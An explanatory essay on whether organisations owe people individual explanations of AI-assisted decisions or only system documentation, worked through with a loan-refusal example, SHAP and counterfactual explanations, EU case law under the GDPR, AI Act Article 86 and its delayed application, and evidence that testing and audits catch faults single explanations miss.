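# Explaining AI decisions: a continuing duty or a matter of documentation

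## What it means to explain an AI decision, and when

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Lawmakers who want to hold those organisations to account have asked them for two kinds of information. An *individual explanation* is an account of why a particular decision about one person came out as it did. *Documentation* is a record of a system's purpose, data, design, tests and limits, which its makers write before anyone uses the system and update when it changes. People use the word "explanation" for both, and much of the argument over who owes an explanation depends on which one the speaker means.

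Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan. A scoring model, which the bank bought from a software company, uses her income and debts to calculate a score of 580. The bank requires at least 600, so it refuses the loan. A loan officer can open the file and overrule the refusal, and a financial regulator supervises the bank.

The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops the AI system and places it on the market. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. The applicant is the *affected person*. The loan officer is the *overseer*, the employee or official who reviews the system's output and can overrule it. "Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an organisation is also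 a provider if it puts a system into service under its own name, so a bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

Under a documentation duty, the regulator gets the most information. It can request the whole file on the model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, lists what financial supervisors expect the file to contain: the model's underlying theory, assumptions, logic, specifications and limitations. The loan officer gets the parts that matter for daily work, such as what the model is for, how accurate it was in tests and which applicants it scores badly. The applicant gets perhaps a paragraph on the bank's website, saying that the bank scores applications automatically and looks at income and debts. This paragraph is the same for every applicant, whether the bank approved or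 rejected them.

An individual explanation duty reverses this order. The applicant gets a letter about her refusal, with her score, the inputs that counted against her and perhaps what would have got her the loan. The loan officer sees the same reasons beside the score. The regulator receives nothing automatically, though it can ask the bank for a sample of letters, or read hers if she complains. However many letters it reads, it won't learn from them how the provider tested the model.

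### When the duty falls due

Either duty must also specify when an explanation is due. Suppose the bank scores 200,000 applications a year and refuses 50,000, the provider issues two new versions of the model in that year, and one in a hundred refused applicants asks why. These invented figures give a sense of how widely the possible duties differ in the number of explanations they would require.

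| When the duty arises | What the organisation produces | Times in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before deployment | Documentation | 1 |
| At each new version | Updated documentation | 2 |
| On request, after a decision | An individual explanation for each person who asks | 500 |
| Automatically, with every adverse decision | An individual explanation for each refused applicant | 50,000 |
| Continuously, to the overseer | Reasons beside every score | 200,000 |

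Someone who calls for "ongoing" explanation could mean any row except the top one, including the second, which is documentation. The AI Act uses the term "post-market monitoring" for collecting and reviewing experience from a system in use to spot any need for correction. A provider that updates its documentation with what it learns is under a continuing duty, even if it never writes to an applicant. Whether to explain a system or a decision is therefore a separate choice from how often to explain it.

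The rows are less clear-cut than they look, because it can be hard to tell what counts as a new version. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining that the provider planned from the start can therefore fall outside the definition. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find the same difficulty in the rules for banks' models, which prescribe steps for changing a model but leave unclear what counts as a change when the model updates itself as new data arrive.

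*Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) describes the EU's right to an explanation as a right to one on request. Answering such a request depends on records from the time of the decision. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant in March, the provider replaces the model in April, and the applicant asks for an explanation in June. The bank can explain the refusal only if it kept her inputs and the March version of the model. Otherwise it can explain only what the present model would have done. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes two duties in the AI Act that produce different records. The required description of a system's architecture, which the provider completes before sale, yields a general diagram of the pipeline, while the logging duty yields a record of events over the system's lifetime. A log is not an explanation, but nobody can construct one later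 without some record of the case.

The timing of an explanation also limits what it can cover. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, point out that before a decision an organisation can explain only how its system works in general, because the reasons for a specific decision do not exist yet. Afterwards it can explain both. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines timing by comparing the moment of the explanation, $t_E$, with the moment of the event it explains, $t_X$. The explanation can come after the event ($t_E > t_X$), before it ($t_E < t_X$) or at the same moment ($t_E = t_X$). The result depends on which event is being explained, and the loan case has two, the score and the refusal. If the loan officer reads the reasons for a score before the bank writes to the applicant, the explanation comes after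 the score but before the decision, and the officer can still change the outcome without having to reverse a decision.

### Whole systems, single outputs and readable models

The terms for explaining a system and explaining one of its outputs vary by field. Technical writers call the first global explanation and the second local explanation. A global explanation describes a model's general patterns, for instance that high debt lowers low earners' scores more than high earners' scores. A local explanation identifies the inputs behind one output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while individual customers mostly want local ones.

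The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws a slightly different distinction. *What goes into an explanation?*, part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation governed a system properly throughout its design and use, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a specific decision. The guidance came under review after the UK passed a new data law in June 2025. Process-based explanation is close to documentation and wider than global explanation. For example, a bank could show that it had vetted its training data carefully without knowing what patterns the model had learned from them.

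How much this matters depends on whether people can read the model. Anyone can follow the if-then branches of a small decision tree from the application to the result, or read a scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concede that when an organisation fully discloses a simple model, a person can in principle predict the reasons for a decision before it happens. In that case the documentation already contains every individual explanation, and the two duties are nearly the same.

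As models grow, they become too large for people to read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes. A decision tree quickly exceeds that limit, and a neural network may have billions of parameters. For a model that people cannot read, the bank needs a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after the decision. Because the method approximates or probes the model, its accuracy is open to question. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that several popular methods give no information about a model's behaviour beyond the prediction unless the model is simple enough.

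### One refusal, explained two ways

A *feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. The best-known method is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. According to a survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, SHAP is among the explanation methods that British financial firms use most.

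For the refused loan, the method starts from four scores. The average over all applicants is 650. The expected score is 620 given only the applicant's income, and 630 given only her debt. Given both, the model produces her actual score, 580. The explanation has to divide the 70-point drop from the average between income and debt.

The obvious procedure is to reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far the score moves at each step, but the answer depends on the order. Reveal income first and it takes the score from 650 to 620, a change of −30. Debt then takes it from 620 to 580, which is −40. Reveal debt first and it accounts for −20, leaving −50 for income. SHAP averages over the two orders:

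- income: (−30 − 50) / 2 = −40
- debt: (−20 − 40) / 2 = −30

The shares sum to −70, the difference between her score and the average. Her low income alone lowers the score by 30 points, and her high debt alone lowers it by 20. The other 20 points come from having both together, which a reader of the bank's letter would not guess. SHAP splits this joint penalty evenly, assigning 10 points to each factor.

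With more inputs the rule is the same, an average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$, $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs already known, and $v(S)$ is the expected score given those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the inputs before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

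Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, one for each input, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The shares must add up to the model's output. A missing input must get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share must not fall.

The proof still leaves some choices open. "Knowing only income" can mean averaging over people who earn what she earns, which is how Lundberg and Lee define it. It can also mean holding her income fixed and drawing debts from the whole population, a version that Günther and colleagues describe as widely used. If low earners tend to carry less debt, the two averages differ, and so do the shares. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so software usually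 estimates the shares from a sample.

The attribution accounts for the applicant's score, but it doesn't include the cutoff of 600, and she wants to know why she was refused. A *counterfactual explanation* addresses this by stating what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Hers might read: "Your income was £28,000. If it had been £33,000, with the same debts, your score would have been 600 and we would have made the loan." The bank can find this explanation by changing the income figure and running the model again, without understanding how the model works internally.

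Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give explanations of this kind with every automated decision, including favourable ones. This goes further than any applicant-facing row of the table above. Ideally, they would give the smallest change that would produce a different result, but they accept that several alternatives may serve a person better than the single nearest one, since the applicant may find it easier to pay off £3,000 of debt than to earn £5,000 more. These explanations describe only the model, not the wider world. If she got the higher income by changing jobs, and the model also counted time with an employer, she might still not reach 600.

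Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show why a list of important inputs cannot replace a counterfactual. They define an explanation as a set of inputs that flips the decision when changed and contains no unnecessary input. One way to test a set is to remove the evidence its inputs provide. In the example above, removing income leaves the debt-only score of 630, and removing debt leaves the income-only score of 620. Both clear the pass mark of 600, so either input alone explains the refusal. If the bank raises its pass mark to 625, only removing income gets her the loan. At 640, removing either one is not enough, and the explanation is income and debt together. The SHAP shares are −40 and −30 in all three cases, because they describe the unchanged model and do not cover the bank's change in lending policy.

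### What the explanation is for

For some people, the attribution is more useful than the counterfactual. Suppose a loan officer is checking whether 580 is a sensible score. If the attribution shows that debt lowered the score by 30 points, and the officer knows that the applicant cleared her debts last week, the officer can tell that the score is out of date. Knowing that £33,000 would have been enough would not help much with that check.

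An explanation may serve oversight, challenge or audit. These purposes correspond roughly to the audiences the ICO lists: staff who work with the system, people subject to its decisions, and outside reviewers. For oversight, the officer has to follow good scores and overrule bad ones, so the explanation must arrive in time and help the officer tell them apart. For a challenge, the applicant has to find something wrong, such as an old salary on file, and get the bank to act on it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) stresses the difference between learning why an organisation made a decision and being able to contest whether it was correct. An applicant may also accept the refusal and want to succeed next year. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell treat helping that applicant as a separate aim, and it is the aim the £33,000 letter serves best.

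An audit examines the whole run of decisions. A regulator looking for discrimination needs refusal and error rates across groups of applicants, and a letter explaining one decision does not contain them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes partly closing this gap with a card that accompanies an individual explanation and states its limitations in terms that professionals and laypeople can understand. Even so, an explanation's success at one purpose is weak evidence that it will serve another. If an experiment found that feature attributions helped loan officers catch bad scores, it would still be unclear whether they helped applicants overturn refusals or helped a regulator find out which applicants the model treats unfairly.

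## The view that each affected person is owed an explanation

Some people think organisations owe every affected person an individual explanation. They start from cases like that of a woman whose bank refuses her a loan. She can correct a mistake, challenge the refusal or plan her next application only if she knows what the decision was based on.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh developed the argument in a 2022 paper, *The Right to Explanation*. It rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after their own interests inside an institution that has power over them. This ability consists of learning the rules well enough to plan around them, and finding mistakes and holding somebody responsible afterwards. The argument applies even when a decision is correct, because an applicant who is refused on hidden grounds still doesn't know how to plan for next year.

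In a legal version of this view, a person's other rights determine what an organisation has to show her, and therefore how much explanation is enough. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of Europe's national consumer organisations, quotes this version from a 2019 article by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski. A person with a right to correct errors must be able to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination must be able to see which factors counted.

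Banks refused people without giving reasons long before they had AI, but *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) argues that the way models work makes the demand for reasons stronger now. A model can pick up correlations that no applicant would guess, such as the one researchers have found between dog ownership and lower creditworthiness. An applicant who lost points for her dog could not learn this from her payslips. The company may also keep the model secret, and even with the code she would probably need an expert to read it.

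### The argument over the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can still give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

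Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2017 that the right did not exist. They argued that lawmakers had kept it out of the binding text and that Article 15 refers to the "envisaged" consequences of processing, meaning future ones. The GDPR uses the same words for what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, before it has made any decision. On this reading, a general description of the system satisfies the law, and the paragraph on the bank's website meets most of the requirement.

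Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and must at least let her use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. A description that fits every applicant equally gives her no grounds for doing so.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

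The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute, for most practical purposes, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment to her. D&B challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019.

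By then, CK had received only a score and a statement that D&B had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score was puzzling because it indicated very good credit, yet she had been refused based on an assessment that she could not afford ten euros a month. D&B supplied nothing further after losing. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the Vienna city authorities told her that the company had done enough, so she sued again.

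The Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should hand over. The expert's list included the data D&B had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, D&B would also have to list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice set a different standard in February 2025. D&B had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Like Kaminski, the Court reasoned from purpose: for automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) is mainly meant to let people use their Article 22 rights to give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. The Court concluded that the article gives "a genuine right to an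 explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued, with recital 71 as support. Dirutigliano and Baldini, writing the same year, still called the right's existence under the GDPR contested, but an organisation that relied on the 2017 reading today would be contradicting the Court's ruling.

Handing over the algorithm does not meet the standard. The Court ruled out both a complex formula on its own and a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise or intelligible. An organisation also can't use complexity as a reason to give no explanation. This standard suits most people who ask, but it serves the few with expert help less well, because an expert could have recomputed CK's score from the formula but not from a plain-language summary.

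The Court suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the bank's £33,000 letter, but the Court said only that the Vienna court could accept it and did not specify which changes D&B should try. The choice of changes affects what CK could do with the explanation. The expert's examples of the data D&B had processed were date of birth, address and sex. If CK had learned that she would have passed if she were ten years older, or a man, she could not have used that to plan, but she could have taken it to a discrimination lawyer.

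The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held this incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure partly answers CK's worry about checking, since a judge can compare an explanation with the model behind it even when she can't. If the Vienna court finds that the score D&B reported to her differed from the one that lost her the contract, D&B must also explain why.

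The Vienna court had to turn this into an order for CK. A parallel case shows the kind of order Austrian judges now make. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports that on 28 May 2025 the country's Federal Administrative Court gave a credit agency four weeks to explain its procedure and principles or face enforcement. The agency had denied making any automated decisions, and its scores for the complainant came to light only during the proceedings. It claimed trade secrets but, despite repeated requests, never submitted the material for the judges to assess. The order came nearly six and a half years after the complaint, which dated from December 2018.

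### When a score counts as a decision

The phone company refused CK, but D&B owed her an explanation because of an earlier judgment about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* recounts that the German court asked whether Article 22 applies when an agency only passes a probability score to another company. In December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that the score is an automated decision if the other company draws strongly on it. If the score did not count as a decision, the agency could decline to explain because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain because it had only a number.

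Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, agrees that the judgment closes this gap but notes that it does not settle when a score stops being decisive or how anyone could prove this.

Courts have since differed on proof. A German regional court's judgment, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presumes that a company that pays for scores lets them guide its decisions, unless shown otherwise. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), is stricter. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in April 2019, and a lower court found that such a company might automatically refuse purchase by invoice or instalments when a score is poor. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside because the lower court had not established that the company had actually made a decision about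 him.

The two courts decided slightly different points, since the Bayreuth presumption concerns what drove a decision and the Austrian case depended on whether there had been one. But the Austrian rule still poses a problem for the view in this section. A customer who finds "pay by invoice" missing from the checkout page may not know whether a score removed it, yet to get an explanation she must first prove part of what she wanted explained.

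Human involvement is the other limit. If the loan officer seriously considers each file and often overrules the score, the refusal isn't based solely on automated processing, and Article 15(1)(h) may not entitle the applicant to an explanation. Many decisions that worry people involve a human, and the AI Act's own right to an explanation is meant to cover them.

### Article 86, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the text. The first of its three paragraphs lets any affected person ask for an explanation of a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision need not rest solely on that output, so a loan applicant can still ask if a loan officer signed the decision. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, exam grading, public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and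 asylum. Article 86 excludes one listed group, safety components of critical infrastructure. Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose bank freezes an account based on a fraud model's output has no claim under Article 86.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, which a court can assess objectively. The last condition is more generous because it requires only that the person herself consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She doesn't have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

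The deployer owes a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the refused loan, the bank would have to say that a model scored the application, that an officer could have overruled the score, and that the score fell below the bank's minimum. The words "main elements of the decision taken" leave it unclear whether the bank must also say why the score was 580. BEUC argues that it must. In its view, the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard applies here too, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both exist to let people act on what they learn.

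Paragraph 2 allows exceptions under EU law or under national law that complies with it. Paragraph 3 affects the right more, because it applies Article 86 only "to the extent" that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR gives an explanation. A fully automated refusal therefore stays under the GDPR, and Article 86 mainly covers decisions that people make with AI's help. The words "to the extent" may allow limited overlap, for instance if a GDPR explanation of a model's logic left out the part that staff played.

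Article 86 is also hard to apply when a company buys a score from another organisation. The Act defines a deployer as an organisation "using an AI system under its authority". In CK's case, D&B ran the system and the phone company took the decision. Read literally, Article 86 applies only if one organisation did both. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR in the SCHUFA case and may have to do the same for Article 86.

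### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026, days before the main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. For the systems in Annex III, it moves Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set the duties of providers and deployers, to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions it. On the face of Article 113, that right has applied since 2 August 2026, sixteen months before the duties it accompanies begin.

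Published summaries describe the postponement differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) limits it to those sections of Chapter III and says the rest of the Act generally applies from August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) uses the broader phrase "obligations for providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems", which taken literally would include the deployer's duty to explain. Article 113 supports the narrower description.

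A deployer who wanted to turn down a request today would have better arguments elsewhere in the Act. Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems "high-risk", is in the postponed part, so a lawyer could argue that no system has that status yet. However, Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Article 111(2) gives the deployer a stronger argument. For high-risk systems already on the market or in service before Chapter III's new date, it applies the Act to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This provision covers every such system now in use.

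A court might reject a reading that leaves Article 86 in force but binding on nobody. If that reading were accepted, its effect would last well beyond 2027, because a bank that kept an old scoring model unchanged would owe no explanation under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. The best reading of Article 113 is that the right applies now, but someone refused a job or a benefit this winter would be unwise to rely on that right alone.

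### Credit, platform work and the future of Article 22

Borrowers have a newer right with fewer of these difficulties. The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied, through national laws, since 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that *involves* automated processing of personal data, so it applies whatever part the loan officer plays in the decision. The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her side and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Under Article 86(3) of the AI Act, this right probably replaces the Act's own right for most consumer loans. Article 86 would then matter most for jobs, benefits, education and insurance.

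The Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Dirutigliano and Baldini describe its Article 11 as a detailed right to human review that includes an explanation. The right covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. For the most serious ones, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Platforms are already subject to the GDPR, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links its Article 22 to a fine of €825 million on Uber.

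In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the GDPR changes are still under negotiation. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected the talks to take at least two to three years (*Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025). If the change passes, organisations will have clearer permission to refuse people automatically, and those people will have more need of an explanation.

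### Rights that wait for someone to ask

The GDPR, Article 86 and the credit directive all require the affected person to ask for an explanation. Critics object that such a right helps hardly anyone. If one refused applicant in a hundred asks, as in the bank example, the other 99 learn nothing. That rate is invented, but CK's history makes a low rate plausible. She had to know that a score was involved and that the law let her ask about it, and then litigate for years over ten euros a month. People with less time or confidence will give up much sooner, and some of them will have been refused in error.

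The AI Omnibus has made this worse by postponing part of Chapter III of the AI Act, including the Article 26 duty on deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Until December 2027, someone refused a job after a human and a model both assessed the application may have a right to an explanation under the Act but no right under it to be told that a model was used.

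BEUC accepts much of this objection and asks the EU for guidelines under which deployers of high-risk systems would explain every automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a consumer, whether or not the consumer asks. If someone does ask and the deployer thinks it owes no explanation, BEUC wants the deployer to have to say why within a short fixed period. If an explanation suggests a breach, the consumer could then complain under Article 85 of the AI Act to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

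Some laws already require companies to explain decisions without being asked. The Platform Work Directive requires this for suspended couriers, and US lenders must state their main reasons when they refuse credit. BEUC's difficulty is that it relies on guidelines. Article 86 gives people a right to *obtain* an explanation, and guidelines can encourage companies to go further but can hardly create a duty that the Act omits. BEUC seems aware of this, since it suggests legislation if guidelines prove too weak. The complaint route also requires a body to receive complaints. As of the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 timeline, only five countries had notified the Commission of a final single point of contact for enforcement, and three more had notified it of a provisional one.

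Defenders of the existing rights also reply that one stubborn person can change things for people who never ask. Twelve days after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), informed the trade body for the country's credit agencies of the ruling, so CK's complaint reached the whole industry. BEUC goes further and claims that such scrutiny pushes companies towards safer and fairer systems, but it offers no evidence. The pressure can apparently be slow to work, since the Austrian agency kept denying its own scores until a court made it produce them.

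### Explaining somebody else's model

A more basic objection is that Article 86 may put the duty on the wrong organisation, the deployer, when the provider has most of the evidence. BEUC wants an explanation to help consumers notice that a system used biased data or that nobody validated it properly. Those facts belong in the technical documentation, which the provider compiles for regulators. According to the list in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, this documentation covers where the training data came from, how accurate the system is for particular groups of people, and the signed test reports. A bank that bought its scoring model did not write this documentation and may never have seen it.

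The Act requires providers to give deployers instructions for use and to build in technical measures that make the outputs easier to interpret. But these duties are also in the postponed sections. If Article 86 applies now, then until December 2027 a bank can owe its customers an explanation without having any right under the Act to the information it needs from its supplier.

One answer is to place the duty to explain on whoever has the knowledge, as the Court of Justice did for credit agencies in the SCHUFA case. Under the GDPR, an affected person can also pursue both the company that made the decision and the one that supplied the score. One Austrian complainant did so after an energy supplier took about a minute to refuse him a contract because of a credit score. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) considered his complaint against the supplier and the credit agency together, found breaches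 of the rules on automated decisions and on information, and set a four-week deadline for a full explanation. Because both companies were part of the same proceedings, neither could simply refer him to the other.

Another answer is that the bank chose its supplier. It can write a right to explanations into the contract, or buy from a company that will agree to one. The Court of Justice has held that complexity doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining, and it would be strange if an organisation could avoid that duty by buying a model it doesn't understand. This is a fair argument against a large bank, but a small lender that takes whatever terms a dominant scoring company offers has much less choice. A strict duty might push it to stop lending to anyone whose score needs explaining.

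Supporters can also point out that a useful explanation needs much less than the provider's whole file. A bank that has the model on its own computers can rerun it and write the £33,000 letter without asking anyone, though a bank that receives only finished scores from an agency can't. Rerunning the model can show an applicant that the bank had her salary wrong, or that a higher one would have been enough. But whatever the bank's contract allows, a rerun can't show her that the provider tested the model on too few people like her, so on that point BEUC's hopes for the individual explanation depend on someone opening the provider's file.

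## The view that documentation and testing protect people better

If the best evidence about a model is in the provider's records, the law could focus on those records. People who hold this view want providers to test a system on many cases, write down the results and keep the record current, and they want experts to check it. They think this would spare more people a wrong decision than sending each person a letter of explanation, because some of a model's worst faults cannot be seen in any single decision.

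### Faults that appear only in bulk

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, a study of software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's treatment costs without using race, and hospitals took a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients got lower scores. Among patients whose scores put them in the programme automatically, Black patients had about a quarter more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

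An individual explanation would have done little to help a patient the software passed over. A letter might have told her, truthfully, that her predicted costs were below the threshold because she had made few hospital visits last year. The fault was the choice to predict costs, which the researchers found by comparing thousands of patients' scores with their health.

Smaller biases are even harder to see from one case. Suppose a provider tests a benefits model on old claims that officials have already settled, and the model wrongly rejects 3% of valid claims from one group and 6% from another. If the test covers $n$ valid claims from each group, the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it, is

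$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times0.97+0.06\times0.94}{n}}$$

With 100 claims from each group, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, about as large as the gap, so the tester could not rule out chance. With 2,000 from each group, it falls to 0.65 points, less than a quarter of the gap. A claimant has only one rejection letter, and even an advice centre that collects thirty has far fewer than it would need to detect the gap.

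Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on American health policy, gives a recent example of what can be learned from totals. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments before the programme pays for them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the figure to 84%. They therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public learned about the pilot's problems because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

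### Who is able to check

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made the best-known case against relying on individual explanations in a 2017 article, *Slave to the Algorithm?* They warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people who receive information can use it to protect themselves. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to do so, just as they lack the time to read privacy notices. Edwards and Veale preferred other tools in the GDPR, such as certification by outside bodies and the impact assessment that an organisation must write before it starts risky processing.

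They also doubted that the GDPR contained a usable right to an explanation, but the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment has made that part of the article out of date. The case supports the rest of it, because most people in CK's position would have had little use for the formula that could be used to check her score, while a regulator can employ an expert to do the checking.

Kate Vredenburgh's argument about self-advocacy is the natural reply. An inspector can establish that a lender's model is accurate and fair, but a refused applicant still won't know how to plan for next year, and the inspector can't know that the salary in her file is out of date. Supporters of documentation can answer the point about the salary, because under the GDPR she can already ask for a copy of her data, whether or not anyone explains the model to her. Their answer about planning is weaker. A published description of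 which factors count in an applicant's favour would help her somewhat, but she still wouldn't know that £33,000 was enough.

### Results before reasons

The strongest arguments for putting test results ahead of reasons come from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to treat mood disorders for decades and still aren't sure why it works. Some treatments with a convincing theory behind them, however, proved useless or harmful in trials. London concluded that demanding explainable systems even when they are less accurate could hurt patients, and that regulators should insist on evidence that a system performs well at the specific task doctors will use it for.

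Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainability in Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. One of their examples is a heat map laid over a chest X-ray to mark the areas that most influenced a diagnosis. The doctor still has to guess which feature of the marked area mattered, and is likely to assume it was the one a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would keep such methods for developers and auditors looking for faults in a whole model, and would use thorough testing to reassure doctors and patients.

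In one such test from the same year, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The system raised alerts in 18% of stays but still missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Reasons printed beside each alert could not have exposed these misses, because the missed patients had no alerts.

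Tests can also miss dangerous errors. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. It had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but that was because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, it might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The rule would have looked accurate in a test on more records from the same hospitals. People caught the problem because they could read the model.

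A defender of London's position can correctly say that the test measured the wrong thing, since predicting deaths under normal care is a different task from deciding who needs that care. But somebody has to suspect this problem before they can design a better test. In any case, the asthma rule was found by reading the whole model, and a provider can record such a reading in its file. The case supports using readable models more than writing to patients.

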